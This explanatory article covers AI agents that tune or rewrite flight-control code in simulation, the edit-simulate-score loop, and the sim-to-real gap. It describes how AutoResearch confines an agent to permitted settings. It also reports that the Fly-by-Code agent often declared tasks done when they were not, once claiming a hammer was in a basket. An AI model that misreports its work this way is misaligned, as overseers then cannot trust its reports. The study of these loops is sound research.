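# AI agents that rewrite flight-control code in simulation, and the safeguards before flight testing

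## What it means for an AI agent to rewrite flight-control code

A flight controller, also known as a control law, is the program that turns measurements of an aircraft's motion into commands to its motors or control surfaces. Engineers have traditionally written that program by hand and adjusted it over many test flights. AI systems now do part of this work in simulation. Software flies a simulated aircraft and scores the flight, an AI system changes the controller, and the cycle repeats, often hundreds of times. Depending on the project, the AI system may change three numbers, a whole program or the weights of a neural network, and all of these are called rewriting code. The difference matters for safety because an engineer can check three numbers at a glance but can't check ten thousand network weights that way.

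### What a flight controller does

A quadrotor, a drone with four propellers, does not stay level by itself. Any small difference in thrust tips it over, so its controller has to correct the motors hundreds of times a second. Each time, the software reads the sensors and estimates the drone's state, which is its current position, velocity, attitude (which way it is tilted and pointed) and rotation rates. It then compares the state with the target set by the pilot or mission plan and sends the motors a correction.

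Most controllers divide this job among nested loops. *Controller Diagrams*, a page in the documentation for the open-source autopilot PX4, describes the usual chain for a multicopter. A position loop turns position error into a desired velocity, and a velocity loop turns velocity error into a desired acceleration. A multicopter has to tilt to accelerate sideways, so the code converts that acceleration into a tilt and a total thrust. An attitude loop then turns tilt error into a desired rotation rate, and the innermost loop turns rate error into motor commands.

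The inner loops run fast and the outer ones can be slower. According to Bitcraze's *Controllers in the Crazyflie*, which documents a small research quadrotor, the rate and attitude loops run 500 times a second and the position and velocity loops run 100 times a second. *Design of a Trajectory Tracking Controller for a Nanoquadcopter* (2016), which used the same drone, explains that an inner loop should settle before the outer loop changes its target, or the two lose synchronization.

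Aeroplanes add a complication because throttle and pitch each affect both speed and height. PX4 handles this by using the throttle to control the aircraft's total kinetic and potential energy, and the pitch angle to control how that total is divided between speed and height. The torque from the control surfaces also grows as the square of the airspeed. A controller tuned tightly for one cruising speed will therefore oscillate at higher speeds and respond poorly at lower ones unless the code scales its output, as PX4's does. This is one reason why good behaviour at one point in the flight envelope, the range of speeds, altitudes, attitudes and loads within which an aircraft may safely fly, is weak evidence of good behaviour at another.

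The core of a simple height controller fits in two lines:

```
error  = target_height - height
thrust = hover_thrust + Kp * error - Kd * climb_rate
```

The numbers `Kp` and `Kd` are gains: they set how strongly the controller reacts. The proportional term, with `Kp`, pushes harder the further the drone is from its target height. The derivative term, with `Kd`, resists vertical speed and so works as a brake. Take a drone of 1 kg that needs 9.8 newtons of thrust to hover, with both gains at 4. When it is 2 metres too low and climbing at 1 metre a second, the thrust comes to 9.8 + 8 − 4 = 13.8 newtons. The drone behaves like a weight on a damped spring, with a damping ratio of

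$$\zeta = \frac{K_d}{2\sqrt{K_p\,m}}$$

where $m$ is its mass. With both gains at 4 the ratio is 1, and the drone rises to its target without overshooting. Change `Kd` to 1 and the ratio falls to 0.25: told to climb one metre, the drone now shoots about 44 centimetres past the target before it settles. The edit is a single digit.

This arithmetic leaves out slow motors and noisy sensors, which limit how high engineers can set the gains. PX4's *Multicopter PID Tuning Guide (Manual/Advanced)* describes what happens when the gains in the rate loop are too high. Too much proportional gain causes fast oscillations, and too much derivative gain amplifies sensor noise until the motors twitch and may overheat. Many controllers also have an integral term (hence PID, for proportional, integral, derivative), which builds up while an error persists, and too much of it causes slow oscillations.

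### Five kinds of rewriting

A controller can be a formula that somebody wrote, or it can be learned. A learned controller is called a policy, and it is usually a neural network that maps the observed state to an action, such as a set of motor commands. If we include policies, an AI system can "rewrite the code" in at least five ways, listed here from the least freedom to the most.

| Kind of change | What the AI system changes | What then runs on the aircraft |
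|---|---|---|
| Choosing gains | Numbers in an existing controller | The same controller with new numbers |
| Editing a training script | The program that trains a policy | The trained policy; the script stays on the ground |
| Rewriting the controller | The instructions of the control law | A new program |
| Reinforcement learning | The weights of a neural network | The network |
| Editing its own software | The agent's own tools, prompts and code | Nothing directly, only whatever the altered agent goes on to design |

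**Choosing gains** is the most modest of these. In an example from *When control meets large language models* (2026), the language model DeepSeek-R1 received a description of a system and returned PID gains of 10.25, 48.6 and 1.4. With those gains, the system reached its target in under a second in simulation, with about 20% overshoot. In a longer version, a program feeds the measured performance back to the model, which proposes new gains. *AgenticControl* (2025) gives its six language-model agents slightly more freedom. One agent picks the type of control law, starting with simple ones, and sets a range for each parameter, while another proposes values within those ranges.

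**Editing a training script** affects the controller only indirectly, by changing how the policy learns. The script builds the network, runs the simulator and trains the policy. In *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy*, Jain and Linares (2026) apply the AutoResearch system to spacecraft problems. The language model may change only the values of existing settings in a marked block, which is much closer to choosing gains than the phrase "edits the training script" suggests. The same phrase would also describe an agent that can edit the whole file, including the simulated physics and the scoring.

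Most people probably imagine an agent **rewriting the controller's program**. In *Code Evolution for Control* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026), the language model GPT-4o wrote and revised Python functions for LunarLander, a simple simulated landing game with four possible actions. A search program kept a population of candidates, scored each one, and prompted the model for variations on the better ones. The best candidate was 59 lines long and split the descent into three bands of height. In the top band, it fires the main engine whenever the craft is falling faster than a set speed. It landed successfully 70% of the time, against 60% for a neural network trained on a similar amount of simulated flying, but its average score was lower (144 against 214). The search scored each candidate on ten episodes, and if the success rates also come from only ten, the difference is one landing. Readability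 is a stronger argument for the code than its success rate, because an engineer can find a threshold in those 59 lines and change it.

A language model can write the structure of a controller and leave its numerical settings to a conventional search, as in *Code to Control* (Ahmed, Tenenbaum and colleagues, 2026). Tuning those settings may account for much of the progress even when an agent is free to change everything. In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) sorted the edits from 121 runs of such agents into nine types, and the most common was adjusting numerical settings. They also took 15 programs from partway through runs on mathematical tasks and tuned only the numbers, with 24 evaluations each. For 13 of the programs, this matched or beat the best score from the full run. None of these tasks involved an aircraft, so the proportions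 may differ for flight control. Still, a claim that an AI system "rewrote the controller" could mean that it invented something new or only adjusted a few settings, and readers need to see the edits to know which.

**Reinforcement learning** trains a policy by trial and error so that it collects more of a numerical reward. The network starts with more or less arbitrary weights. At each time step it receives the state and outputs an action, and the simulator computes the next state along with the reward, perhaps a small positive number for staying near the target and a large negative one for a crash. After many such flights the training algorithm adjusts the weights so that actions which led to more reward become more likely, and the cycle repeats. Formally, the algorithm looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximises the expected total

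$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} R\big(s_t, \pi(s_t)\big)\right]$$

where $s_t$ is the state at step $t$ and $R$ is the reward. People write the reward and choose the network, but nobody writes the rule by which the aircraft flies. The network in Guo and colleagues' comparison had about 10,000 weights and trained for a million steps, and none of those weights corresponds to a line an engineer could review. The categories can also mix: *Reinforcement Learning Based Prediction of PID Controller Gains for Quadrotor UAVs* (2025) uses learning only to supply the gains of a conventional quadrotor controller.

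A self-rewriting AI, in the literal sense, edits its own software. A coding agent is a language model that can read, edit and run code repeatedly to reach a goal. The tools and instructions around the model are also code, so the agent can edit them too. *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) describes an agent that modifies its own code repository. The system keeps an archive of variants and admits only those that still run and can still edit code. In *Hyperagents* (2026), Zhang, Zhao and colleagues also made the part that proposes improvements editable. They kept the underlying language model fixed, and in the main experiments they kept the evaluation fixed as well. They tested the system on coding, reviewing papers, grading mathematics and designing rewards for robots. Reward design is the closest of these to flight control, but even there the agent revises the software that designs the rewards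 rather than a vehicle's control software.

### Designer and pilot

In reinforcement learning, the policy that learns also flies the vehicle, whereas a coding agent usually designs a controller that flies without it. Jain and Linares state that their language model runs experiments offline and the resulting policy flies the spacecraft. Speed is a practical reason for this division. An inner loop that runs 500 times a second allows two milliseconds for each pass, and Ahmed and colleagues point out that calling a language model for every action adds delays that can rule out real-time use.

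News about AI and aircraft is often about pilots in this sense. In December 2022, developers loaded AI software into the X-62A, a modified F-16, and it controlled the jet in flight, according to *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. DARPA (2026) has since announced tests on F-16s converted from ordinary fleet aircraft. *AI-controlled F-16 begins autonomous flight testing for DARPA* (Taylor, 2026) reports that the equipment that lets the AI agent fly those jets leaves the F-16's core software unchanged. So an AI agent can fly a fighter without a person or an AI rewriting its core software. The US Air Force's research laboratory (AFRL, 2026) used the same arrangement in orbit, where a neural network controlled a small satellite's orientation after an uplink from the ground.

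People still do much of the rewriting in these programmes. AFRL's *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* credits the team with over 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software across 21 test flights of the X-62A. When a Lockheed Martin agent later flew the same aircraft, the company's engineers corrected the code, according to The Aviationist's *Lockheed Martin Tests Missile Evasion AI on X-62 VISTA* (2026).

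It also matters which layer of software an AI system wrote. *Robot builds a robot's brain* (2025) describes a drone command station that worked on a real drone. An AI model wrote every line of the station's code, which covered mapping, telemetry, mission planning, safety protocols and a web interface, but this software sits several layers above the loops that keep a drone level.

Changes to a controller differ in when they are made as well as in who makes them. Most of the changes described so far happen before flight, and the aircraft takes off with a finished controller. *Exploiting Light To Enhance The Endurance and Navigation of Lighter-Than-Air Micro-Drones* (2026) describes a drone whose designers tuned its gains entirely in simulation and copied them unchanged to the real vehicle. Under PX4's tuning guide, human pilots should land before changing a parameter. *MetaTune* (2026) instead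 uses a learned policy to adjust the gains during simulated flight. This cut tracking error by about 40% at high speed under the strongest disturbances, but fixed gains were already well matched to calmer conditions. The numbers a controller uses can also change in flight without any change to its code. When PX4 scales its output with airspeed, for example, the numbers vary from second to second, but the rule that produces them stays as its engineers tested it.

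### Why the work happens in simulation

A flight simulator here is a program that takes motor commands, applies equations of motion and returns what the sensors would read. In software-in-the-loop simulation, the real autopilot code runs on an ordinary computer. ArduPilot is another open-source autopilot, and its *SITL Simulator (Software in the Loop)* describes compiling the same code for a PC and feeding it sensor data from a model of the aircraft. The autopilot and the simulator can advance in lockstep, each waiting for the other. PX4's *Simulation* explains that this lets a simulated flight run faster than real time or pause while a developer steps through the code.

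A hardware-in-the-loop test runs the flight code on the real flight computer, on a bench, while a simulator supplies the motion and the motors stay off. PX4's *Hardware Simulation* says that this exercises more of the flight code and can reveal problems that don't appear on a desktop computer. Many research loops use a simpler setup than either a bench or a desktop test. Guo and colleagues' lander is a Python function called by a game, with no autopilot around it, so its score doesn't show whether the code would finish in time on a flight computer.

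Simulation is attractive mostly because it costs less than flight testing. A simulated crash destroys nothing, which NXP's *PX4 simulation* gives as a reason to try modified software in simulation first. A developer can also compare two versions fairly by repeating the same gust on the same simulated aircraft. Simulation can also run far more flights. Lockheed Martin's *Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit* describes billions of simulated missions within hours of training. No flight-test programme could give a trial-and-error learner that much experience or absorb the crashes from its early attempts.

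### From an edit to a flight

The agent edits code within the editable region, the part it is allowed to change. An evaluator, which the agent must not be able to alter, then flies the simulated aircraft and returns a score. This cycle repeats until time or money runs out. Engineers must then determine whether the best candidate flies well or only scored well because of a flaw in the simulator or the scoring. They freeze that version, prove what they can about it and test the rest, finishing with bench tests on the real flight computer. For flight, they can add an independent onboard monitor that overrides the controller before the aircraft leaves a safe region. The first flights proceed in small steps with a safety pilot who can take control at any moment. Whoever approves the finished controller must also decide which later edits need a new approval. Flight tests remain necessary however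 good the simulator is. An Air Force official quoted by AFRL called it critical to fly agents after training them, to "validate the difference from the simulator to live flights".

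## The loop of editing, simulating and scoring

An agent that improves a controller in simulation repeats one short procedure:

```
best  = starting controller
score = fly(best)
while no stopping rule applies:
    candidate = agent(task, best, history)
    result    = fly(candidate)
    add candidate and result to history
    if result is better than score:
        best, score = candidate, result
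```

Here `fly` is the evaluator, and `history` is the log of earlier attempts. Programmers call this pattern autoresearch, or the "Karpathy loop" after the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. In Karpathy's experiment, agents ran hundreds of unattended trials on a script of about 630 lines that trains a small language model. *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026) reduces the method to fixed data, a fixed metric and one file that the agent may edit. The method works for any task that can be scored quickly and automatically, including a simulated flight.

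### From reading to stopping

At the start of each pass, the agent reads a description of the task, the current code and the results so far. A language model retains nothing between calls by itself, so the agent can learn only from past attempts recorded in its prompt or files.

The agent then proposes an edit, and most loops check that the edit is usable before they count it. In *Heuristic Learning for Active Flow Control Using Coding Agents* (2026), agents write programs that control a moving fluid, and every proposal has to run immediately as a controller, use only the official interface to the simulation and stay within the actuators' limits. Guo and colleagues, whose moon-landing programs appeared in the previous section, give the lowest possible score to a program that crashes or returns an invalid action.

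Next, the evaluator flies the candidate. One flight could flatter a controller that happened to start in an easy position, so the score is usually an average over several:

$$f(\pi) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{t} R\big(s_t^{(k)}, \pi(s_t^{(k)})\big)$$

The inner sum is the total reward from flight $k$, and $K$ is the number of flights.

The loop then keeps or discards the candidate. The simplest rule is to keep it only if it beats the version it came from. *RHO* (Elmaaroufi, Svegliato and colleagues, 2026) used this rule for programs that control simulated robot arms, but some runs also kept ties, to give the search more varied programs to build on. Scores vary by chance, so a narrow win may be luck, and a careful loop requires a candidate to win by a margin. A loop can also reject any candidate without a machine-checked proof, even if it flies well.

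Finally, the search needs a stopping condition, which can be a budget, a target score, a long period without improvement, or the agent's own judgement that it has finished, though that judgement is unreliable.

### Tuning a height controller

The height controller from the previous section shows the loop at its smallest. Let $e$ be the height of a 1 kg drone minus its target height. Hover thrust cancels gravity, so any extra thrust accelerates the drone, and the error obeys what engineers call a double integrator:

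$$\ddot e = u, \qquad u = -k_p e - k_d \dot e$$

Substituting the second equation into the first gives $\ddot e + k_d \dot e + k_p e = 0$, the same damped spring as before, with a natural frequency of $\omega = \sqrt{k_p}$. When its damping ratio $\zeta = k_d / (2\omega)$ is below 1, the drone overshoots by this fraction of the distance it was told to climb:

$$\exp\left(\frac{-\pi\zeta}{\sqrt{1-\zeta^2}}\right)$$

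Suppose the evaluator commands a climb of one metre and measures how long the drone takes to get within 5 cm of its target and stay there. The agent may change only the two gains, which start at $k_p = 4$ and $k_d = 1$. With these gains the drone overshoots by 44%, as before, and swings up and down for more than five seconds.

The agent reads the log, recognises an underdamped response and raises $k_d$ to 2.8. The damping ratio becomes 0.7, the overshoot drops to about 5% and the drone settles in under a second and a half. The score improves, so the loop keeps the edit. To speed up the response, the agent then raises $k_p$ to 100, which increases the natural frequency from 2 to 10 radians a second, and sets $k_d$ to 2 × 0.7 × 10 = 14 to keep the damping ratio at 0.7. The new controller responds five times faster with the same overshoot, and the loop keeps this edit too.

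| $k_p$ | $k_d$ | Damping ratio | Overshoot | Time to settle within 5 cm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 0.25 | 44% | 5.4 s |
| 4 | 2.8 | 0.7 | 5% | 1.45 s |
| 100 | 14 | 0.7 | 5% | 0.29 s |

The result of this search depended on the choice of score. Control engineers often add up the squared error over the whole flight instead. With $k_p$ at 4, that total is 0.53 for a $k_d$ of 2.8 and 0.50 for a $k_d$ of 2, so an agent minimizing it would have settled on 2. The drone would then overshoot by 16%, which matters if there is a ceiling just above the target height. Either score keeps improving as the agent raises $k_p$ and $k_d$ together, because the equations include no thrust limit or motor delay.

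Ordinary optimisation software can tune two gains, so the job hardly needs a language model. *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues, 2026) compared such software with language models on Karpathy's original task. Each method ran three times, with 24 hours of training time on a graphics processor per run, and the score was a prediction error that started at about 0.991. When every method could change only the same 14 settings, a standard optimiser called TPE reached 0.9768. A language model reached 0.9904, which was worse than picking settings at random (0.9873). The language model stayed close to its starting point, taking steps about a tenth the size of those taken by CMA-ES, another standard optimiser.

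The language model did better when it could rewrite the code. A mid-sized open model reached 0.9814 that way, and Claude Opus 4.6, a leading model in early 2026, reached 0.9770, about the same as TPE. The best result (0.9739) came from a hybrid in which CMA-ES made most of the proposals and Opus could override it on 30% of the trials. None of this involved flying, and stronger models have come out since, but the results suggest using an optimiser for a controller's gains and a language model for its structure, much as Ahmed and colleagues did.

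### How AutoResearch limits the agent

Jain and Linares built AutoResearch, their system for spacecraft problems, so that a language model could run this loop without being able to tamper with it. Every problem is a folder with the same four files, and the loop runs on any folder in that format.

| File | Contents | Who or what changes it |
|---|---|---|
| `program.md` | Plain-language description of the goal, the metric and the permitted changes | The researchers |
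| `train.py` | Settings, simulated physics, training and evaluation | The agent, through a separate program, and only the settings |
| `family.json` | Target score, baseline and best result so far | The loop's control program |
| `runs.jsonl` | One line for every completed experiment | The training script, which only adds lines |

The settings are near the top of `train.py`, between two marked lines. The physics, the example trajectories and the evaluation are below the second line, where the agent can't change them. The agent submits the name of a setting and a new value, and a separate program makes the change in the file. The program refuses any name that isn't already there, so only a human can add a new setting.

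Choosing which settings the agent can change is therefore a safety decision. On one of the two test problems, a spacecraft has to dock without entering a forbidden sphere around its target. Most of the twelve settings are routine choices such as the learning rate or the width of the network, but one turns on or off a safety filter, which corrects thrust commands that would take the craft into the sphere. Jain and Linares let the agent control that switch on purpose, as one of the choices it had to get right. In a system meant for flight, engineers would have good reason to keep the switch off the agent's list.

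On every turn, the language model has to fill in one of two forms instead of answering in free text. One form proposes an experiment and the other is for stopping. A proposal must include a hypothesis, the new values, the part of the search space they belong to, how they should help, and a comparison with the best result so far. It must also include a failure prediction, a number written down before the run that would count against the hypothesis. This makes it harder to explain away a bad result afterwards.

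The control program also rejects any combination of settings that the agent has already tried. Agents in less restricted searches waste effort on repetition. In the 121 runs that Pelleriti and colleagues examined, about 30% of the lines that agents added were exact copies of lines deleted earlier in the same lineage, typically about five iterations before. This share grew over time in 118 of the runs.

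A language model could also do well by finding the answer in the files. AutoResearch therefore has a blind mode, which removes the target and the baseline from the description and cuts the history down to settings and scores. The agent still sees the range of values each setting accepts, but no hint of which are good. Jain and Linares used blind mode for both campaigns they reported. Blind mode can't remove what the model learned in training, such as which learning rates usually work.

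The campaign ends when it runs out of time, money or permitted experiments, when it reaches the target, or after three failed or invalid proposals in a row. It also ends when six successful runs in a row fail to beat the earlier best by more than the measured noise. If the agent asks to stop before reaching the target, the control program allows this only after at least six experiments covering at least four parts of the search space. It always rejects a claim of success that the score doesn't support.

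The campaigns used Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the agent and took 57 experiments for a rendezvous problem and 23 for the docking. The average miss distance in the rendezvous fell from about 16 metres to about 10 centimetres. Jain and Linares then audited this result statistically.

### One best version or a population

AutoResearch and the height example both use hill climbing: they keep one best version and accept only changes that improve on it. Running several trials at once is faster, but the loop still builds on one version at a time. In *Agent Stack for ML Training Lifecycle* (2026), every candidate in a round starts from the current best, and the loop waits for all of them to finish before it picks a new one.

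A hill-climber that changes one number at a time can get stuck even on the height controller. With gains of $k_p = 4$ and $k_d = 2.8$, the drone settles in 1.45 seconds. Raising $k_p$ alone to 100 causes a 64% overshoot and increases the settling time to 2 seconds. Raising $k_d$ alone to 14 makes the drone sluggish, and it takes 10 seconds to settle. The loop would discard both edits, although together they give the fastest controller in the table. An agent that accounts for damping will change both gains at once, but in a program of several hundred lines, nobody may know which changes need to be made together.

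Evolutionary search, which Guo and colleagues used, avoids this by keeping a population of programs. New programs replace only the weakest, so a candidate that looks mediocre at first can survive long enough to become useful.

Elmaaroufi and colleagues extended this with a rule for keeping specialist programs. They tested it on seven simulated robot-arm tasks, such as stacking cubes and wiping up a spill, with many starting positions. A new program first had to beat its parent on a small sample of these cases. The search then kept it as long as it was the best program on at least one case that no other surviving program covered. At the end, the search selected the program with the highest average score across all cases.

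The winning program succeeded in 70% of 700 trials, 90% of which used starting positions that the agent hadn't seen in training. A coding agent working alone in one session, with no limit on turns, reached 30%. Elmaaroufi and colleagues attribute the difference to keeping a population of programs. The programs' family tree gives that some support, since the winner came from one of the few productive branches. But the full search cost $2,821 in model calls, while the single session cost $3.19, and the lone agent tended to stop early. A hill-climber with the same budget as the full search would be a fairer comparison, and it might close part of the gap.

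Searching with a population of programs also wastes iterations. Pelleriti and colleagues ran each search for 100 iterations, then traced the best program back to its starting program. The chain was typically six edits long on mathematical tasks and four on programming contests, so most iterations went to branches that contributed nothing to the final program.

### What the agent learns from a flight

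A score indicates that a landing went badly, but not why. Guo and colleagues compared three ways of prompting GPT-4o on LunarLander, a simple landing game, which differed mainly in how much information the model received about each flight. The program receives eight numbers that give the lander's position, speed, tilt and rotation, and whether each leg is touching the ground. It then either does nothing or fires the left, right or main engine. A good landing earns 100 to 140 points, a crash loses 100, and fuel use lowers the total. A flight counts as a success at 200 points or more.

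One approach followed FunSearch, an earlier system that evolved programs for mathematical problems. This approach showed the model a series of programs from worse to better and asked it to continue the series. Another, Evolution of Heuristics, used five kinds of instruction, such as "combine these parents" or "change the parameters". The third, EvoEngineer, added flight statistics, descriptions of the failures and hints about the task. For example, if crashes tend to follow a fast descent near the ground, the model can change the code to brake earlier.

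| Search | Calls to the model | Average reward | Successful landings |
|---|---|---|---|
| FunSearch | about 45 | 9 | 22% |
| Evolution of Heuristics | about 45 | 6 | 16% |
| EvoEngineer | about 45 | 67 | 40% |
| EvoEngineer, longer run | about 200 | 143.6 | 70% |

Guo and colleagues attribute the difference to the richer feedback. But across five repeats, EvoEngineer's reward had a standard deviation of 56, about as large as its lead over the other two. The hints also contained human knowledge about landing, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the feedback from that of the advice. The longer run produced the 59-line program described in the previous section, which was better than the 80-line program from the shorter run, but Guo and colleagues give no spread for the longer run's results.

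Hu, Tong and colleagues (2025) ran a cleaner test of feedback in *Multimodal LLM-Assisted Evolutionary Search for Programmatic Control Policies*. They added pictures of each flight to Evolution of Heuristics, so that a model that reads images could see where the craft had drifted or tipped over. The versions with and without pictures started from the same programs and each had a budget of 2,000 requests to GPT-4o-mini. They also compared PPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm, which trained neural policies on the same number of simulated episodes. The second game, Car Racing, requires continuous steering around a track.

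| Method | Lander, training | Lander, test | Racing, training | Racing, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO (neural policy) | 1.03 | 0.85 | 99.2 | 94.5 |
| Programs, no pictures | 1.05 | 0.78 | 89.8 | 79.3 |
| Programs, with pictures | 1.09 | 0.82 | 98.1 | 96.4 |

A lander score above 1 means the craft landed safely from every starting position, and a racing score of 100 means a perfect race. The pictures helped on both games, especially racing, and with them the programs matched PPO overall. All three methods did worse on the test cases than in training. Training used only five starting positions for the lander programs and four tracks for the racing programs, so each search could partly fit its code to those cases.

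### Writing a second program to check the first

Pictures from the flight help only if the camera was pointing the right way. Lee, Seo and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *Fly-by-Code* with a drone that carries a robot arm. The agent, Claude Opus 5, wrote programs for jobs such as taking a hammer from a board and dropping it into a basket across the room. These programs call ready-made functions to look, move and grip. A conventional planner and flight controller turn those calls into motion, so the agent never edited the code that keeps the drone in the air.

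The agent in this loop doesn't see its score, so after each attempt it has to judge whether the job is done, and it was often wrong. In one trial, the agent declared success because the gripper had opened above the basket's estimated position and the hammer had disappeared from view. The hammer wasn't in the basket, which was outside the picture.

Lee and colleagues added a step between the attempt and the decision. The agent lists what it can't confirm and writes a second program to check. That program can fly the camera to a better viewpoint. In one trial, it found both tools on the floor although the task program had reported them in place. It can also run physical tests. When cartons kept rotating as the drone pushed them, the agent tried pushing at different points, measured how the cartons turned and used the results to choose where to push next. In a task with an undisclosed weight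 limit, the agent tested a 1.2 kg load, found that the drone would not lift it, and regrouped the bottles into lighter loads. These experiments can't count toward the score, because the evaluator records it before they run and the simulator resets before the next attempt.

Over 60 trials on six tasks, with up to ten revisions each, this step raised the success rate from 31.7% to 75% and reduced false declarations of success from 25 to 5. A detailed record of every action, with pictures, helped less, with a success rate of 48.3% and 19 false declarations. Newer models also benefited. OpenAI's Astra, working as a coding agent, went from 60% to 100% on a task that involved opening a cabinet. The step raised the average cost of model calls per trial from $9.60 to $17.10, but the cost per success fell from about $30 to $23 because more trials succeeded. The detailed record had an even lower cost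 per success, at just under $20.

Lee and colleagues then ran two of the finished programs, unchanged, on a real drone. The drone completed the tool task in four of five trials and the cabinet task in three of five, in runs of eight to nine minutes. The programs called functions with the same names as in simulation, but on the real drone those functions used its own sensing and low-level control. The trials therefore tested the agent's task logic much more than any flight-control code.

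A loop can also fail between attempts. In a small experiment in 2026, Claude flew an aircraft in the desktop simulator X-Plane through a Python autopilot that it rewrote between attempts. It crashed twice and never landed. One of the crashes happened while no controller was running. X-Plane runs in real time unless someone pauses it, so the aircraft keeps flying while the autopilot is off, and no change to the autopilot's gains would have prevented that crash. In a typical research loop, the simulated aircraft moves only while the candidate program is running, so this kind of crash can't happen. The remedy is to pause the simulator or keep a simple controller running while the agent edits the code.

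### Readable programs and neural policies

Some of these loops produce a program and others a neural network. A program's clearest advantage is that people can read it. Guo and colleagues print a simplified version of their best lander program, which fires the main engine when the craft falls faster than 1.0 in the top altitude band, 0.5 in the middle and 0.2 near the ground, in the game's own units. The braking rule comes first in every band, so a craft that is both leaning and falling too fast will fire its main engine before it straightens up, and push itself sideways. An engineer reading the code can question that order and swap two lines. A neural network may have the same flaw, but engineers could find it only by testing.

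The size of this advantage depends on the program. Hu and colleagues asked 20 graduate students in computer science to review their programs, and the students reported that they could understand the code, which is much easier than finding a dangerous fault in it. The robot-arm code from Elmaaroufi and colleagues spans several files and calls neural networks to recognise objects and plan grasps, so a reader can follow the logic but not the perception it relies on. With AutoResearch, a reader can follow every change the agent made to the settings, but a neural network would still fly the spacecraft.

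Neither programs nor neural networks clearly perform better in these games. The programs with picture feedback roughly matched PPO, and the 59-line lander had mixed results against it. Guo and colleagues attribute the lander's lower average reward to its fixed thresholds, which either bring the craft down precisely or fail abruptly, while a neural network handles cases in between more smoothly. This would matter in the inner loops of a real aircraft, which need smooth commands. Programs did well in Car Racing, the game that comes closest to requiring such commands, but neither comparison tested an inner flight-control loop.

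Reinforcement learning needs a great deal of simulated flying, which is cheap on a local computer, whereas each language model call in a code search costs money. Guo and colleagues argue that code search would have the advantage on physical vehicles, where each flight takes time and risks damage. Their experiment offers little support for this, because the program and the neural policy each used about a million simulated steps. Hu and colleagues provide better evidence, since their search found good lander programs within about 5,000 episodes, well ahead of PPO. Stronger models also need fewer attempts. With GPT-5-mini in place of GPT-4o-mini, the same search matched its earlier Car Racing score after 346 requests instead of 2,000.

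## Why simulated performance can fail on a real aircraft

A simulation score measures how well a controller performs under the simulator's equations. The sim-to-real gap is the difference between that performance and the same controller's performance on the physical aircraft. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing et al., 2025) distinguishes this loss of performance from its cause, the mismatch between simulated and real physics. Every simulator has some mismatch. A robust controller can fly well despite it, but even a small mismatch can cause a controller to fail if it depends on the simulated physics being exact.

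### What simulators leave out

The simplest simulators give the controller the drone's exact state and apply its commands at once. On a real drone, the sensors, state estimator, computer and data link all add delay. *E2E-Fly* (2026), which describes a system for training quadrotor controllers, warns that unmodelled communication delay often causes rapid oscillations and can end in complete loss of control. The motors also lag, because a propeller can't change speed instantly. In *E2E-Fly*, the motor's time constant, the time it takes to make about 63% of a commanded change, is 35 milliseconds. The electronics that drive the motors may also filter or limit commands in ways the manufacturer doesn't disclose.

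Thrust also depends on battery voltage, which drops under load and varies with temperature and age, so the same command can produce less thrust late in a flight. *Quadrotor Navigation using Reinforcement Learning with Privileged Information* (2025) lists battery voltage, along with mass and the thrust coefficient, among the errors that leave a steady difference between expected and actual thrust. If a weak battery cuts the thrust of the height controller's 1 kg drone by 10%, the drone sinks until the proportional term makes up the loss, because the controller has no integral term. It ends up 27 cm too low with $k_p$ at 4, but only 1 cm too low with $k_p$ at 100. High gains reduce this kind of error, which is one reason engineers want them.

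Aerodynamic models are usually weakest near the edge of the flight envelope. A basic model makes thrust proportional to the square of propeller speed, but fast flight and the wake of another drone both change the airflow through the propellers. *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Geles, Bauersfeld et al., 2026) describes racing drones trained in simulation. The simulator corrected the basic thrust model with real data and represented the air each drone pushes down as a stream of particles, but the paper still calls its airflow model very coarse. Wind is even harder to model because turbulence is chaotic. Simulators often leave these disturbances out or replace them with simple random noise, although real gusts have structure in space and time.

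Many simulators add sensor noise of a fixed size, while real sensor errors change with temperature, lighting and motion, and tend to persist from one reading to the next. Most simulators also treat the airframe as rigid, although real frames bend and vibrate under load. *One Net to Rule Them All* (Ferede, Blaha and colleagues, 2025) describes high-speed tests of small racing quadcopters in which the propellers shook the accelerometer past its limit of 16 g. A simulator with a perfect accelerometer would not have revealed this problem, which the team fixed by mounting the flight computer on soft gel pads.

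### How much delay the height controller can take

Leaving delay out of a simulation can reverse the ranking of two controllers. In the height controller example, the loop kept the version with gains of 100 and 14 because it settled five times faster than the one with gains of 4 and 2.8, but the equations assumed no delay. With a delay, each correction responds to where the drone was a moment ago, and a correction that arrives late enough adds to a swing instead of opposing it.

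To find out how late is too late, engineers imagine a sine wave travelling once around the loop, from height error to thrust and back to height. Slow waves come back larger and fast ones come back smaller. At the crossover frequency $\omega_c$ the wave comes back the same size. For this controller and a 1 kg drone, that happens when

$$\frac{\sqrt{k_p^2 + k_d^2\,\omega_c^2}}{\omega_c^2} = 1$$

The solution is 3.09 radians a second for the slower controller and 15.4 for the faster one. The phase margin is the extra lag, measured as an angle, that the loop can take at this frequency before it becomes unstable:

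$$\phi = \arctan\left(\frac{k_d\,\omega_c}{k_p}\right)$$

Both controllers have a phase margin of about 65 degrees, or 1.14 radians, because they have the same damping ratio. An engineer who checked only this figure would call them equally safe. But a delay of $\tau$ seconds adds a lag of $\omega_c\tau$ radians, so the same delay uses up more of the margin in a faster loop. The longest delay that each controller can take is

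$$\tau_{\max} = \frac{\phi}{\omega_c}$$

which comes to 1.14 / 3.09 = 0.37 seconds for the slower controller and 1.14 / 15.4 = 0.074 seconds for the faster one.

| | Slower controller | Faster controller |
|---|---|---|
| Gains ($k_p$, $k_d$) | 4, 2.8 | 100, 14 |
| Simulated settling time | 1.45 s | 0.29 s |
| Crossover frequency | 3.09 rad/s | 15.4 rad/s |
| Phase margin | 65° | 65° |
| Longest tolerable delay | 370 ms | 74 ms |
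| Longest tolerable delay with a 40 ms motor lag | 330 ms | 43 ms |

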